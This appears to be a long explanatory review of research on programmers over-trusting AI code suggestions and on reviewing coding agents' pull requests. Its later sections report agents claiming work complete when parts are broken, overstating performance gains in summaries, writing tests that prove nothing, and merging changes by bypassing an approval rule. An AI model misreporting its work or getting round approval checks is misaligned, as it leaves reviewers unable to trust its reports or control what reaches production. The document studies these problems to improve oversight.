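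For code, a simplified version of this account fits in one line. Let *q* be the chance that a suggestion is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the mistake, *B* the time an undetected mistake would cost, and *c* the time the check takes. Checking saves time on average when

*q* × *d* × *B* > *c*.

If 10% of suggestions are wrong, a check finds 80% of mistakes, and an undetected mistake wastes 10 minutes, each check saves an expected 0.1 × 0.8 × 600 = 48 seconds. A 20-second check is therefore worthwhile, but a two-minute check isn't. If the model is wrong only 2% of the time, the expected saving falls to about 10 seconds, and even the 20-second check takes longer than it saves. The programmer may also count only their own time in *B*, although wrong dates mostly harm the shop.

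A designer can therefore make suggestions easier to check, direct programmers' attention to the likely mistake, or prevent them from skipping the check. None of these gives programmers the knowledge they may need to check the code. Anyone can verify a path through a maze by following it, but the participant in Perry and colleagues' experiment who tested the message-signing code didn't know what else to test for.

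### Showing values beside the code

To see what code does at each step, programmers normally add commands that print the values, run the program, and match each line of output to a line of code. A live programming editor runs the code continuously and displays the values beside it. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues built LEAP, a Python editor of this kind, for suggestions from OpenAI's now-obsolete text-davinci-003 (*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, 2023). A similar display for the British shop's JavaScript would show `month = 3` and `day = 4` next to the line that splits 03/04/2026. A programmer who knows that the customer meant 3 April could see the mistake at once.

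Seventeen people, 15 of them students, took part in the experiment. Eight had the display, and nine had to press a button to run the code. Everyone got the same two tasks, each with five ready-made suggestions and a 10-minute limit.

One task was to return the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of the five suggestions was correct. In the text `agagtgt`, for example, `ag` and `gt` both occur twice, so the answer should be `ag`, but a suggestion that ignores the tie rule may return `gt`. Someone who sees only `gt` has little reason to doubt it. LEAP also shows the counts, which reveal the tie.

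Three of the nine people without the display submitted a wrong solution to this task and thought it was right, while nobody with the display did. In the other task, which involved analyzing a table of data about dogs, three people without the display ran out of time before working out which suggestions were right, and nobody with it did. One person failed both tasks, so the six failures came from five people. Ferdowsi and colleagues count the three timeouts as under-reliance, but running out of time isn't the same as rejecting correct code.

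The numbers are too small to establish that the display prevented these failures. If it had no effect, all three failures in a task would still fall in the group of nine about 12% of the time, and all three would fall in the same group, whichever it was, 20.6% of the time.

Of the three people who submitted a wrong solution to the letter task, one never ran the code. The other two tried only one suggestion on the supplied text and overlooked the tie. One of them had chosen a suggestion partly because its comments said it resolved ties alphabetically, but the code did not. Five of the eight people with the display found the problem by looking at the intermediate values, compared with one person without it.

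On the data task, people with the display spent about 14% of their time in the panel of suggestions, compared with 30% for people without it, and reported less mental effort. On the letter task, the display group's median time was nearly four minutes longer, though this difference could be due to chance. Among people whose solutions were correct, the display group was 10 seconds faster. People who overlook a mistake finish sooner, so a company that judges a design by speed alone may choose one that makes errors harder to notice.

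Live programming needs a complete program and a suitable input, since 05/05/2026 would hide the mistake here too.

### Asking about tests before showing the code

A tool can also do some of the work of finding an input that reveals an error. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, which has a language model write several versions of a function and several tests. TiCoder runs every test on every version before showing any code. Then it shows the programmer one test at a time and asks whether the function should behave as the test describes.

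In one of the researchers' examples, a function should accept a text only if it consists of two sequences of lowercase letters joined by one underscore, such as `aa_bb`. The model writes three versions, of which only the third is right, and three tests, of which the first two are wrong:

| Test | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 (right) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a text that starts with a capital | Passes | Fails | Fails | 1/2 |
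| Accepts `aa_bb_cc` | Passes | Passes | Fails | 1/2 |
| Accepts `aa_bb` | Passes | Passes | Passes | 0 |

The score measures how evenly a test divides the versions. It is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger, so a test that splits the versions in half scores 1 and a test on which they all agree scores 0. TiCoder asks about the test with the highest score because either answer eliminates many versions.

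Before the programmer answers any questions, TiCoder ranks the versions by how many tests they pass, which puts Version 1 first and the right version last. Suppose it asks whether the function should accept a text that starts with a capital, and the programmer says no. TiCoder discards Version 1, which accepts such texts. The test with `aa_bb_cc` now divides the remaining two versions evenly and scores 1, so TiCoder asks about it next. The programmer says no again, and TiCoder discards Version 2. The programmer has found the right version by answering two questions about behaviour, without reading any code, and can keep the approved tests for later.

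Fifteen programmers, some from Microsoft and some PhD students, tried three forms of the tool on three small Python tasks. For each task, they had to pick the correct version from a set written mostly by GPT-3.5, or say that none was correct. The first form showed five versions in random order. The second asked people to confirm or reject two tests, then showed the versions that matched their answers. The third showed only each test's input and asked people to supply the result.

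| | Five versions, no questions | Confirm or reject tests | Supply the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (out of 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time are not. A shorter list explains only a small part of the gain, because someone choosing at random would be right 20% of the time with five versions and 25% to 33% of the time with the three or four that remained after correct answers. The tests probably also gave people something concrete to reason about and run.

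However, Fakhoury and colleagues had selected tests that were sure to eliminate one or two wrong versions, and useful tests may be scarcer in practice. They also ran the method on larger sets of problems. On one set, answering a single question raised GPT-4-turbo's success rate from 69.8% to 80.7%. In these runs, a program used the correct solution to answer each question, so the figures are an upper limit for real users.

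A real user's wrong answer about a test can eliminate every correct version of the code. One task was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that is missing from a sorted list. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with 0 as the result agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the result wrote 3. The researchers suspect that some people would also have confirmed a test that wrongly gave 3. Confirming a proposed result is easier than working it out, but it leaves room for automation bias.

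TiCoder's scoring rule can also put the most useful test last. If all the versions of `parseDate` read the month first, the shop most needs a test that expects 3 April from 03/04/2026, but that test would fail on every version and score 0.

### Highlighting likely mistakes

Just as a spelling checker underlines suspicious words, an interface can highlight suspicious tokens in code so that programmers don't have to examine every token equally closely. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared highlighting tokens to which the model assigned a low probability with highlighting tokens that programmers are likely to change.

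The date function shows why the two can differ:

```
const [month, day, year] = text.split("/").map(Number);
```

A model trained mostly on American code may give `month` a probability of 95% but `const` only 60%, because `let` would work equally well. A display that highlights improbable tokens would then mark `const`, which is correct, but not `month`. Highlights based on records of what British programmers had changed would mark `month` and `day`.

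To find out what people change, the researchers had nine programmers correct code written by Codex, with six people working on each piece. They called the resulting record an edit model, and highlighted tokens that at least four of the six had changed. Thirty other programmers at a large technology company then each completed three tasks using the same code: one without highlights, one with improbable tokens highlighted and one with highlights from the edit model. The two kinds of highlighting marked about the same number of characters.

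| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to need changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit 10 minutes) | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Participants worked faster with the edit model's highlights than when improbable tokens were highlighted. The difference in speed between the edit model's highlights and no highlights narrowly missed statistical significance, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the right highlights save effort than that they lead to more correct code.

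Participants changed 65% of the tokens that the edit model highlighted, compared with 46% of the same tokens when they had no highlights. Highlighting improbable tokens hardly affected how often people changed them, perhaps because many highlights fell on harmless words such as `if` and `return`. One participant said there were so many highlights that they ignored them all.

The edit model had ideal conditions because it was built from other people's corrections to exactly the same code. A commercial tool would have to predict corrections to code nobody has edited yet. It could learn from records of past edits, but these include only the mistakes people noticed. If most programmers accept the month-first function unchanged, the edit model will predict that the line needs no correction.

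Highlighting also can't mark missing code. In a task about writing numbers in base 7, the suggestion wrongly added a zero to every result, and the edit model highlighted only that zero. Deleting it was enough to pass the supplied tests, but the code still mishandled a special case. Three of the nine people with this highlight submitted code with that mistake, compared with three of ten who saw improbable tokens highlighted and two of eleven with no highlights, so the highlight didn't clearly make the mistake more common. But several participants said they assumed code without highlights was correct, so highlighting could itself lead to over-reliance.

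Better probabilities may not solve the problem with improbable tokens. Engineers can recalibrate a model so that, for instance, predictions it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. *When to Answer and When to Defer* reports that recalibrating code models often improves this match without making the probabilities better at ranking predictions by their chance of being right. If a model gives every suggestion a 90% probability but only 60% are right, changing every probability to 60% makes them accurate, but the programmer still doesn't know which suggestions to check.

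A highlight can also leave people unsure what to do. One participant didn't know whether to delete the highlighted code, add to it or change the whole line. Ivie, a tool that Yan, Hwang and colleagues presented in 2024, places short explanations beside newly generated code. In a lab study, programmers understood the code better with Ivie than with a comparison tool. For `parseDate`, an explanation reading "takes the first number as the month" would state the assumption where it matters. HILDE combines explanations with highlights.

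### Leaving a gap instead of guessing

A tool can leave out an uncertain guess instead of marking it. In *From Guessing to Placeholding*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to write the predictable parts of a suggestion and put placeholders where they would otherwise have to guess. The programmer presses Tab to move to each placeholder and fills it in. If the date order is unclear, for example, the model might write `const [__, __, year]`, and the programmer decides whether the day or the month comes first.

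Researchers at Tencent began by analyzing 3 million interactions between programmers and a code completion tool. In 61% of cases, programmers either edited a suggestion after accepting it or rejected it and then wrote code that was more than 80% similar to it. Many suggestions were apparently right except in a few places.

Whether a gap is better than a guess depends on two costs. Let *F* be the cost of filling a gap, *R* the cost of repairing a wrong guess, and *p* the probability that the model's best guess is right. The guess costs (1 − *p*)*R* on average and the gap always costs *F*, so the gap is cheaper when

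*p* < 1 − *F*/*R*.

If filling a gap takes one second and repairing a wrong guess takes four, the tool should leave a gap whenever *p* is below 75%. At 60%, repairs would average 1.6 seconds per guess, compared with one second to fill a gap. This treats *R* as repair time only. If wrong guesses sometimes go unnoticed and the average time lost to each is a minute, the tool should leave a gap whenever *p* is below about 98%.

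Zhu and colleagues also state the rule in terms of entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible tokens. They prove that, if the possible tokens are about equally likely, leaving a gap is better than guessing when the entropy exceeds ln(*R*/(*R* − *F*)). The rule can fail when the probabilities are uneven. With the values of *R* and *F* above, the threshold is about 0.29. If one token has a probability of 95% and a thousand others share the remaining 5%, the entropy is about 0.54, but guessing is clearly better. The researchers accept that real probabilities are uneven. When they applied fixed thresholds to existing models, badly placed gaps cancelled out the benefit of the good ones.

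They therefore trained models on examples from the logs. Where the programmer's final code differed from the suggestion, they replaced the differing part with a gap. On 523 test cases where human annotators had agreed a gap was necessary, one 7-billion-parameter model left at least one gap in 68% and matched all of the expected code, including the position of the gaps, in 32%.

In a trial with 1.8 million interactions, the average number of cursor movements and edits per suggestion fell from 4.9 with ordinary completions to 3.1 with placeholders. Reading and editing time fell from 3.3 to 2.3 seconds, even though the suggestions were slightly longer.

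These are large savings on a realistic scale, but the trial didn't count undetected errors. Programmers may have spent less time reading because there were fewer mistakes to repair, or because they trusted the completed parts and looked only at the gaps. The training data also have the same weakness as the edit model, because if a programmer accepted the month-first function unchanged, it became an example of code that needs no gap. Placeholders help when the model's confidence is low, but a model with high confidence in the month-first reading will fill in the wrong order instead of leaving a gap.

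### Showing what an edit replaces

When a tool changes existing code, the programmer has to judge both what it adds and what it removes. In *Towards More Effective AI-Assisted Programming*, Vaithilingam, Glassman and colleagues studied how to display such changes in Microsoft's Visual Studio. The editor already offered suggested changes behind a lightbulb icon, but programmers rarely opened it. The researchers tested 19 designs in seven small studies with 61 programmers.

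For one-line changes, some designs showed only the new code, in grey, while others showed it with the old code. All eight participants in the first comparison preferred a diff with the new code beside the old. People often didn't remember exactly what they had written, so when a design replaced it on the screen, they weren't sure what had changed. Some accepted a change, undid it to see the original, and repeated this several times to understand the difference.

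Suppose the shop's function correctly begins with `[day, month, year]`, and a tool that is supposed to add a check for impossible dates also changes the order to `[month, day, year]`. The new line looks ordinary on its own, but a diff also shows the old order, which gives the programmer a reason to ask why the tool changed it.

Longer changes need more space, but most participants who were asked about length didn't want to scroll to see a whole suggestion. Seven of eight disliked a pop-up window, and several complained that it covered the code. For replacing a name throughout a copied block, people preferred a display that highlighted each place and described the replacement once. None of the eleven people who compared this with a full diff chose the diff, which several found cluttered.

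Microsoft then released two of the designs. In a two-week trial of the single-line diff, programmers accepted 176% more changes than before. Grey text for insertions led to 3.5 times as many regular users. These results show that people noticed and used the suggestions, but not how many of the accepted changes were wrong. The laboratory studies examined whether people noticed, understood and liked the designs, not whether they caught planted mistakes. The designs could plausibly help people find errors, because nobody can object to a deletion they can't see, but this research didn't test that.

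### Making people pause

The designs described so far leave the programmer free to press Tab without reading the suggestion. A cognitive forcing function limits that freedom, for example by making people wait before they see the AI's explanation. In their paper on mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct advice.

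An invented example shows how these effects can cancel out. Suppose a tool shows 70 right suggestions and 30 wrong ones. Without a pause, a programmer accepts 65 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. With a pause, they accept 55 right and 10 wrong. Counting the wrong suggestions they reject, they make 75 correct decisions in both cases. The pause halves the number of wrong suggestions accepted, but the programmer loses 10 usable ones and spends more time. That is worthwhile for code that handles payments, but not for a script that someone will run once.

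People may dislike the measures that help them most. In the earlier experiment, participants performed best with the designs they least liked and least trusted. If a company lets its developers vote on a forced pause, they will probably reject it, even if it prevents mistakes.

TiCoder can also force a pause, because the programmer has to answer questions before seeing the code. An editor could require programmers to enter what `parseDate("03/04/2026")` should return before they can accept the function. A programmer at the shop would enter "3 April" and then see that the suggestion returns 4 March. During a plain delay of the same length, the programmer might not think about the date order.

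Labeling code as AI-written is a milder intervention. In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, labels made reviewers spend longer on the code, but reviewers could ignore them.

A tool can also delay the suggestion instead of the decision. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) reports a two-month trial of this with professional developers. They accepted 4.9% of suggestions with no delay, 15.4% with a fixed delay, and 18.6% when the tool adjusted the delay to the situation. The share they rejected without reading fell from 8.3% to 0.36%. Developers who reject code unread may reject correct suggestions, so better timing could reduce under-reliance. Whether it also helps them notice errors is unknown, because the figures don't separate correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

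### Criticism from another model

An AI critic is a model that comments on code to help a person find mistakes in it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes an early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained partly on code into which people had inserted bugs. CriticGPT found more bugs than the human reviewers the researchers had hired, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did alone, and found about as many real ones.

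CriticGPT is now history, but false alarms remain a problem for any critic, and they become more prominent as code improves. Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong functions and 10% of right ones:

| Wrong functions among 1,000 | Real problems flagged | False alarms | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |

The critic is equally good in both rows. In the second, however, a programmer who investigates every warning finds no error six times out of seven, and may reasonably stop reading them. By the cost-benefit account, a warning is useful only if it is quick to check. A programmer can confirm or dismiss "03/04/2026 returns 4 March" in seconds, but has to reread the whole function to check "date handling may be unreliable".

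A critic can also miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. If neither model has the shop's location, one may write month-first dates and the other may not flag them. Suppose that 100 functions each contain one mistake, and that half of the mistakes depend on facts the critic doesn't have. If the critic misses all 50 of those and 20% of the rest, 60 remain. A programmer who would have found half of the 100 alone would miss 10 more by relying only on the critic. Combining the critic with the programmer's own review would be better, provided that a clean report doesn't make the programmer check less carefully.

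More recent evidence from programmers at work is limited. In Bappy and colleagues' study, one developer asked a model to find problems in code it had just written, and it found some. But we can't tell from one success how many problems a model would miss when asked this way, or how many false alarms it would raise.

### How large an experiment would have to be

The experiments that measured correctness involved 15, 17 and 30 people. The next table shows roughly how many people an experiment would need to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. It assumes that each person judges one wrong suggestion.

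| Over-reliance without the design | With the design | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | About 60 |
| 30% | 15% | About 120 |
| 30% | 20% | About 290 |

With groups of eight and nine people, the LEAP experiment could have detected only a very large difference. Researchers can get more data from each participant by having them judge many suggestions or try every design, as the TiCoder and highlighting studies did. But one person's decisions resemble each other, so 100 decisions by 10 people provide less information than 100 decisions by 100 people.

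Small samples are even less useful for finding out who benefits from a design. Highlights might help experienced programmers, who know how to fix the marked code, but only worry beginners. In the highlighting study, people with less than a year of Python experience passed 8% of the tests across all conditions, compared with 52% for those with more than five years. But the first group had only four people, far too few to show which design worked best for them.

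Short sessions also can't show whether people pay less attention to a design as they get used to it. Participants may notice a highlight or consider a question because it is new to them. After many suggestions, they may start confirming tests automatically.

The trials at Tencent and Microsoft were large enough to detect small effects, but they recorded editing effort or acceptance instead of undetected mistakes. A company could measure undetected mistakes at that scale by giving a new display to a random half of its developers for several months and comparing how many wrong suggestions each half accepted. The people judging the suggestions shouldn't know which display the developer used.

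## What changes when an agent delivers a finished change?

Suppose the British shop's programmer asks a coding agent for a monthly sales report. An hour later, the agent opens a pull request that changes 12 files. In the summary, it writes that the report groups orders by month and that all 48 tests pass. The month-first `parseDate` is in the ninth file, and the programmer has to spot it in code they didn't watch the agent write.

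A larger change has more places for mistakes, so a single decision to accept it is more likely to let one through, even if the code is no worse per file. If each of the 12 files independently has a 3% chance of containing a mistake, about 31% of such changes contain at least one. A reviewer who finds 80% of mistakes would miss at least one in about 7% of these changes, compared with 0.6% of single-file changes. If the reviewer's attention fades over so many files and they find only half of the mistakes, that 7% rises to about 17%.

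Besides accepting or rejecting a change, reviewers can also ask the agent to revise it, or fix it themselves before merging, so a merged pull request may include a good deal of human work.

A diff shows only the code that a change touches, but the best objection may concern code elsewhere. The shop may already have a tested date function in another file. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, analysed 92,042 comments that people had left on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. In one case, a reviewer pointed out that people used another existing function more often than the one the agent had documented. The true share is probably higher, because Farrag's program misses many such references. These comments were more common in larger projects, whether the pull request came from an agent or a person, so reviewers need to know the surrounding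 code in both cases.

### Planning, waiting and reviewing

For *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), researchers watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes, then asked each to draw a diagram of how they supervise an agent. The study started from an older model of how people supervise automated systems such as aircraft autopilots, which treats judging the result as part of monitoring. The developers described judging the result as a separate stage.

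In the resulting framework, a developer plans the task, then monitors the agent or waits. When the agent finishes, the developer reviews the work and either tells the agent what to correct or fixes it by hand, then reviews it again. Developers may also update the standing instructions that the agent reads before its next task.

While waiting for an agent to finish, some participants supervised another agent, and one watched YouTube. Developers who look away see the result but not the choices that led to it, which makes their review more important. One participant explained that a plan never captures everything they want, and that the agent fills the gaps with guesses they notice only during review. A plan to "group orders by month", for example, leaves the agent to guess how the shop writes its dates.

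The participants rarely reviewed a change in a single pass. One first checked how many of the agreed tests passed, then tried the feature by hand. Developers on Reddit described preparing for the review. One wrote a "change contract" that listed the files the agent could modify, the expected behaviour and what the agent must leave alone. A reviewer can also compare the diff with this contract.

The framework describes how developers work but doesn't identify which habits catch the most mistakes. Park and colleagues also showed participants the older model before they drew their diagrams, which may have influenced the stages they named.

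### Approving actions along the way

Agents also ask developers to make decisions before there is finished code to review. While building the sales report, the agent might ask permission to run a command that converts every date in the shop's database. The diff would show the code for the new report but not the converted dates, and rejecting the pull request wouldn't change them back.

Developers who read an agent's code carefully don't always look closely at the actions it asks them to approve. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance.

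The shares for individual kinds of action were smaller than the share for "at least one of seven", ranging from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Approving a familiar, harmless command without much thought can be sensible. The 203 respondents described their own habits, and the survey didn't cover whether any of these approvals caused harm.

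Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were no more cautious than those who didn't. Of those who knew of one, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could have both heard of more problems and approved more requests. Developers who inspected diffs, however, reported more care with four kinds of action, including destructive commands. They may be more careful in general, or seeing exactly what will change may make a request easier to judge.

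Some developers may be watching the agent work and interrupting it instead of approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, draws on records of millions of sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Experienced users more often let the agent act without asking for approval, but they also interrupted it more often than new users did. They may have learned to step in only when something looks wrong. They may also give the agent longer or harder tasks, which offer more occasions to interrupt.

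In the survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. Developers who watch may therefore catch a misunderstanding early, but only while they are paying attention, and a command can finish before they react.

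### Summaries and passing tests

A pull request usually opens with the agent's summary of its work. In the same survey, 41% of developers said agents often reported a task as complete when parts were missing or broken.

Pull requests meant to make software faster are a good test of such summaries, because other people can measure the speed. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 of them, opened by six agents in public projects up to October 2025. They re-ran 23 that developers had rejected and whose descriptions included a measurement. In six, the improvement was at least half of what the agent had claimed, and in 13 it did not appear at all. One of these descriptions described a technique that was missing from the code, and another compared "before" and "after" measurements that both came from the same version. The re-runs were rough, with three repetitions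 each and mostly small workloads built by an AI agent.

A reviewer can expose a weak claim in an agent's summary just by questioning it. On one pull request, a reviewer asked Copilot how much time its change would save in practice. Copilot replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described", and the pull request was closed without being merged.

Qi and colleagues found no sign that impressive summaries persuade people to merge. Rejected pull requests had longer descriptions overall, but this was because some agents write longer descriptions than others. Codex (OpenAI's coding agent, not the older model of the same name) typically wrote about 40 words, and Copilot nearly 400. Within each of the three main agents, merged and rejected pull requests had descriptions of similar length and contained numerical claims about equally often. But nobody gave reviewers the same code with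 different summaries, so a summary might still affect how carefully they read.

Passing tests are also easy to overrate. Although the pull requests were meant to improve speed, only 11% included a test or benchmark of it. In several of the rejected ones, the agent's new tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the change had improved anything. A reviewer can check for this by running the new tests on the old code.

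That check won't help if the agent bases the code and the tests on the same wrong assumption. A test that expects 4 March from 03/04/2026 fails before the agent writes the month-first `parseDate` and passes afterwards, as a good test should. The 48 passing tests show that the code does what the agent thinks the shop wants.

### What rejections reveal

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, show that a rejection often does not mean a reviewer caught a mistake. They started with 9,799 closed agent pull requests that they classed as human-reviewed, and read 353 of the rejected ones closely.

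| What the researchers found | Rejected pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer reporting that the code didn't work | 126 | 35.7% |
| Workflow reasons, such as a duplicate, a newer version or inactivity | 110 | 31.2% |
| No visible reason | 117 | 33.1% |

Peralta and colleagues conclude that agent failures were not the main cause of rejection, but this depends on what caused the unexplained rejections. Among the 236 rejections with a visible reason, 53% were due to agent failures. Failures would account for 69% of all rejections if every unexplained one was a failure, and 35.7% if none was.

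Some of the pull requests labeled "human-reviewed" may also have been closed without anyone reading the code. The researchers say they removed pull requests without human comments, yet they describe the unexplained third as having no visible comments or failed checks.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 562 rejected pull requests. No person had meaningfully engaged with 228 of them, 142 were duplicates, and 99 had failed automated tests or other checks. The researchers attributed only 34, or 6%, to incorrect or incomplete code. Both studies draw on AIDev, a public collection of agent pull requests, so they don't independently confirm each other, although Qi and colleagues use a later version.

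Some rejections don't involve a human decision. Devin, another coding agent, closes its own pull requests after seven days without activity. This may help explain why workflow reasons accounted for 45% of Devin's rejections in Peralta and colleagues' sample, but 17% of Codex's.

### Differences between agents, tasks and sizes

Ehsani and colleagues also calculated how often people merged each agent's work, using 33,596 pull requests from popular projects. The data end in August 2025, so the figures describe older versions of these agents.

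| Agent | All tasks | Documentation | New features | Bug fixes | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 92% | 81% | 82% | 68% |
| Cursor | 65% | 74% | 60% | 68% | 46% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 75% | 57% | 57% | Only 3 cases |
| Devin | 54% | 71% | 54% | 43% | 35% |
| Copilot | 43% | 61% | 38% | 42% | 27% |

The table doesn't rank the agents by code quality, because who decides whether to merge differs between them. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code generally open pull requests through the user's account, and in Qi and colleagues' data that user usually did the merging too. Copilot and Devin use their own accounts, so someone else has to decide. The high rate for Codex therefore includes many cases of people accepting work they had requested. This can't fully explain the differences between agents, because people merged only 42% of Cursor's performance fixes even though they were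 usually judging their own agent's work.

Documentation had the highest merge rate of the four tasks for every agent, and performance work had the lowest for every agent with enough cases. With all agents combined, people merged about 71% of new features and 64% of bug fixes, but for every agent except Devin, they merged bug fixes at least as often as features. The combined rate is lower for bug fixes because Copilot and Devin, which have the lowest merge rates, did a larger share of the bug fixes than of the features.

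People merge smaller changes somewhat more often. In a random pair of one merged and one unmerged pull request from Ehsani and colleagues' data, the unmerged one has more changed lines about 58% of the time. Among the performance fixes, people merged 62% of those that changed at most one file of the product's own code, compared with 51% of those that changed three or more.

Deletions also made up a larger share of the changed lines in merged performance fixes (26%) than in rejected ones (15%), and the difference held within the same agent and the same project. People may find it easier to approve code that replaces existing lines than code that adds a new mechanism beside them. But small replacements may also be less likely to go wrong, and these data can't separate ease of review from quality.

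### Why a merge is weak evidence of checking

Qi and colleagues found that a project's past merge rate for agent pull requests predicted merges of performance fixes better than anything they measured about the code. In projects where people had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests, they merged 33% of the performance fixes, compared with 84% in projects where they had merged over 91%.

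In the projects that take nearly all agent changes, people merged 96% of Codex's performance fixes. Of those merged, 97% had no review from anyone other than the account that opened them. A project that merges every change also merges any that are wrong, so its merge rate doesn't show how many were correct.

Written discussion of agents' pull requests is rare. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) found that 90.6% of 33,596 pull requests had no review comments, including 98.2% of those by Codex. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests closely and found no visible reviewer feedback or corrections in 79.1% of them.

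Someone may have checked an agent's code even if nobody commented on it. The person using the agent may have read the diff and run the program before opening the pull request, and good code may need no comment. Khelifi and colleagues, cited by Farrag, compared agents' pull requests with people's and found that the typical one in each group had no comments on its code.

Careful checking seems less likely when changes are merged very quickly. In Qi and colleagues' data, people merged 306 performance fixes they had opened through their own accounts, 209 of them within an hour. One of these, a 19-line change to wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying sound, was supposed to store the results of a calculation for reuse. The owner merged it after four minutes. The new code checks the current sound against a saved copy, but it never saves one, so it repeats the calculation every time.

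Qi and colleagues also re-ran 30 merged performance fixes, more thoroughly than the rejected ones. Eighteen delivered the improvement, three fell short of the agent's claim, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 behaved differently from the old code on inputs their tests didn't cover. The researchers chose changes that included tests and could be built and run, so these proportions may not hold for merged changes in general. But the results show that a change can pass its tests and be merged without matching its summary.

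### When an agent gives the approval

Many companies require someone other than the author to approve a change. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) describes how this worked at Bashi AI, a London financial technology startup where he is the technical lead. In the first half of October 2026, the team merged 263 changes into the main version of its software, not counting routine updates by a bot. Each had been approved from an account other than the author's and had passed the automated check.

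For 71 of them, or 27%, the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Sometimes the agent was passing on his decision, and sometimes he had left the decision to the agent. GitHub showed an ordinary approval by Manji in both cases, and he kept no record of which was which, so the 71 approvals don't establish whether a person looked at the code. At other times during the 12 weeks he studied, agents also merged changes by bypassing the approval rule.

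Two engineers reviewed most of the other changes, and Manji asked them about their process. One usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line" and used agents to read the code, run the tests and draft the review. This engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to block the change. A reviewer working this way may still miss problems the agents missed. The other engineer looked at the tests the agent had written and watched for unnecessary complexity.

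Both engineers said their reviews were most useful when they compared the code with something outside the diff. One found a test that failed in three of five runs on their own computer, although the automated check had passed. The other tried boundary values, the inputs at the edge of what the code should accept. These are two people's answers to their own technical lead, so they illustrate good practice but don't show how common it is.

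The volume of code helps explain why neither engineer claimed to read everything. On days when someone approved changes, the median was 6.5 approvals per person. A typical agent-written change that an engineer approved changed 922 lines. Reading 6.5 changes of that size, or about 6,000 lines, in an eight-hour day would mean reading more than 12 lines a minute without a break.

Developers in other companies describe a similar shift. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 83% said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least half of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. Understanding code they hadn't written was the most demanding, and 55% had difficulty reviewing large changes or changes to several files. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

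### What carries over from single suggestions

The best-supported finding is that a developer's acceptance of code doesn't show whether the code is correct. This applies to merging a change as well as to pressing Tab to accept a suggestion, and the re-run performance fixes provide direct evidence.

Outside knowledge helped people avoid security mistakes in Perry and colleagues' experiment. Accounts from Bashi AI's engineers suggest that developers also need it when an agent delivers a finished change.

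Fregnan and colleagues' experiment on file order used a change to five files, so reviewers may well overlook mistakes in the later files of an agent's pull request. But people wrote the code in that experiment, and an agent's summary could alter the effect by directing reviewers to certain files.

Researchers don't yet know how often reviewers approve an agent's incorrect changes. The studies of public pull requests didn't involve planting mistakes and counting how many reviewers found them. The closest evidence is Bappy and colleagues' study, in which few developers caught security problems. However, those developers wrote the prompts themselves and weren't reviewing an agent's finished pull request.

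Other effects remain untested on whole changes. A developer who has approved an agent's plan may be anchored to it and judge the code by whether it follows the plan, even if the plan was wrong. Someone who asks several agents for the same change may favour the first one they open. Showing a program's values beside its code helped some people with short functions, but nobody knows whether it would help a reviewer find a problem they don't suspect in one of 12 files.
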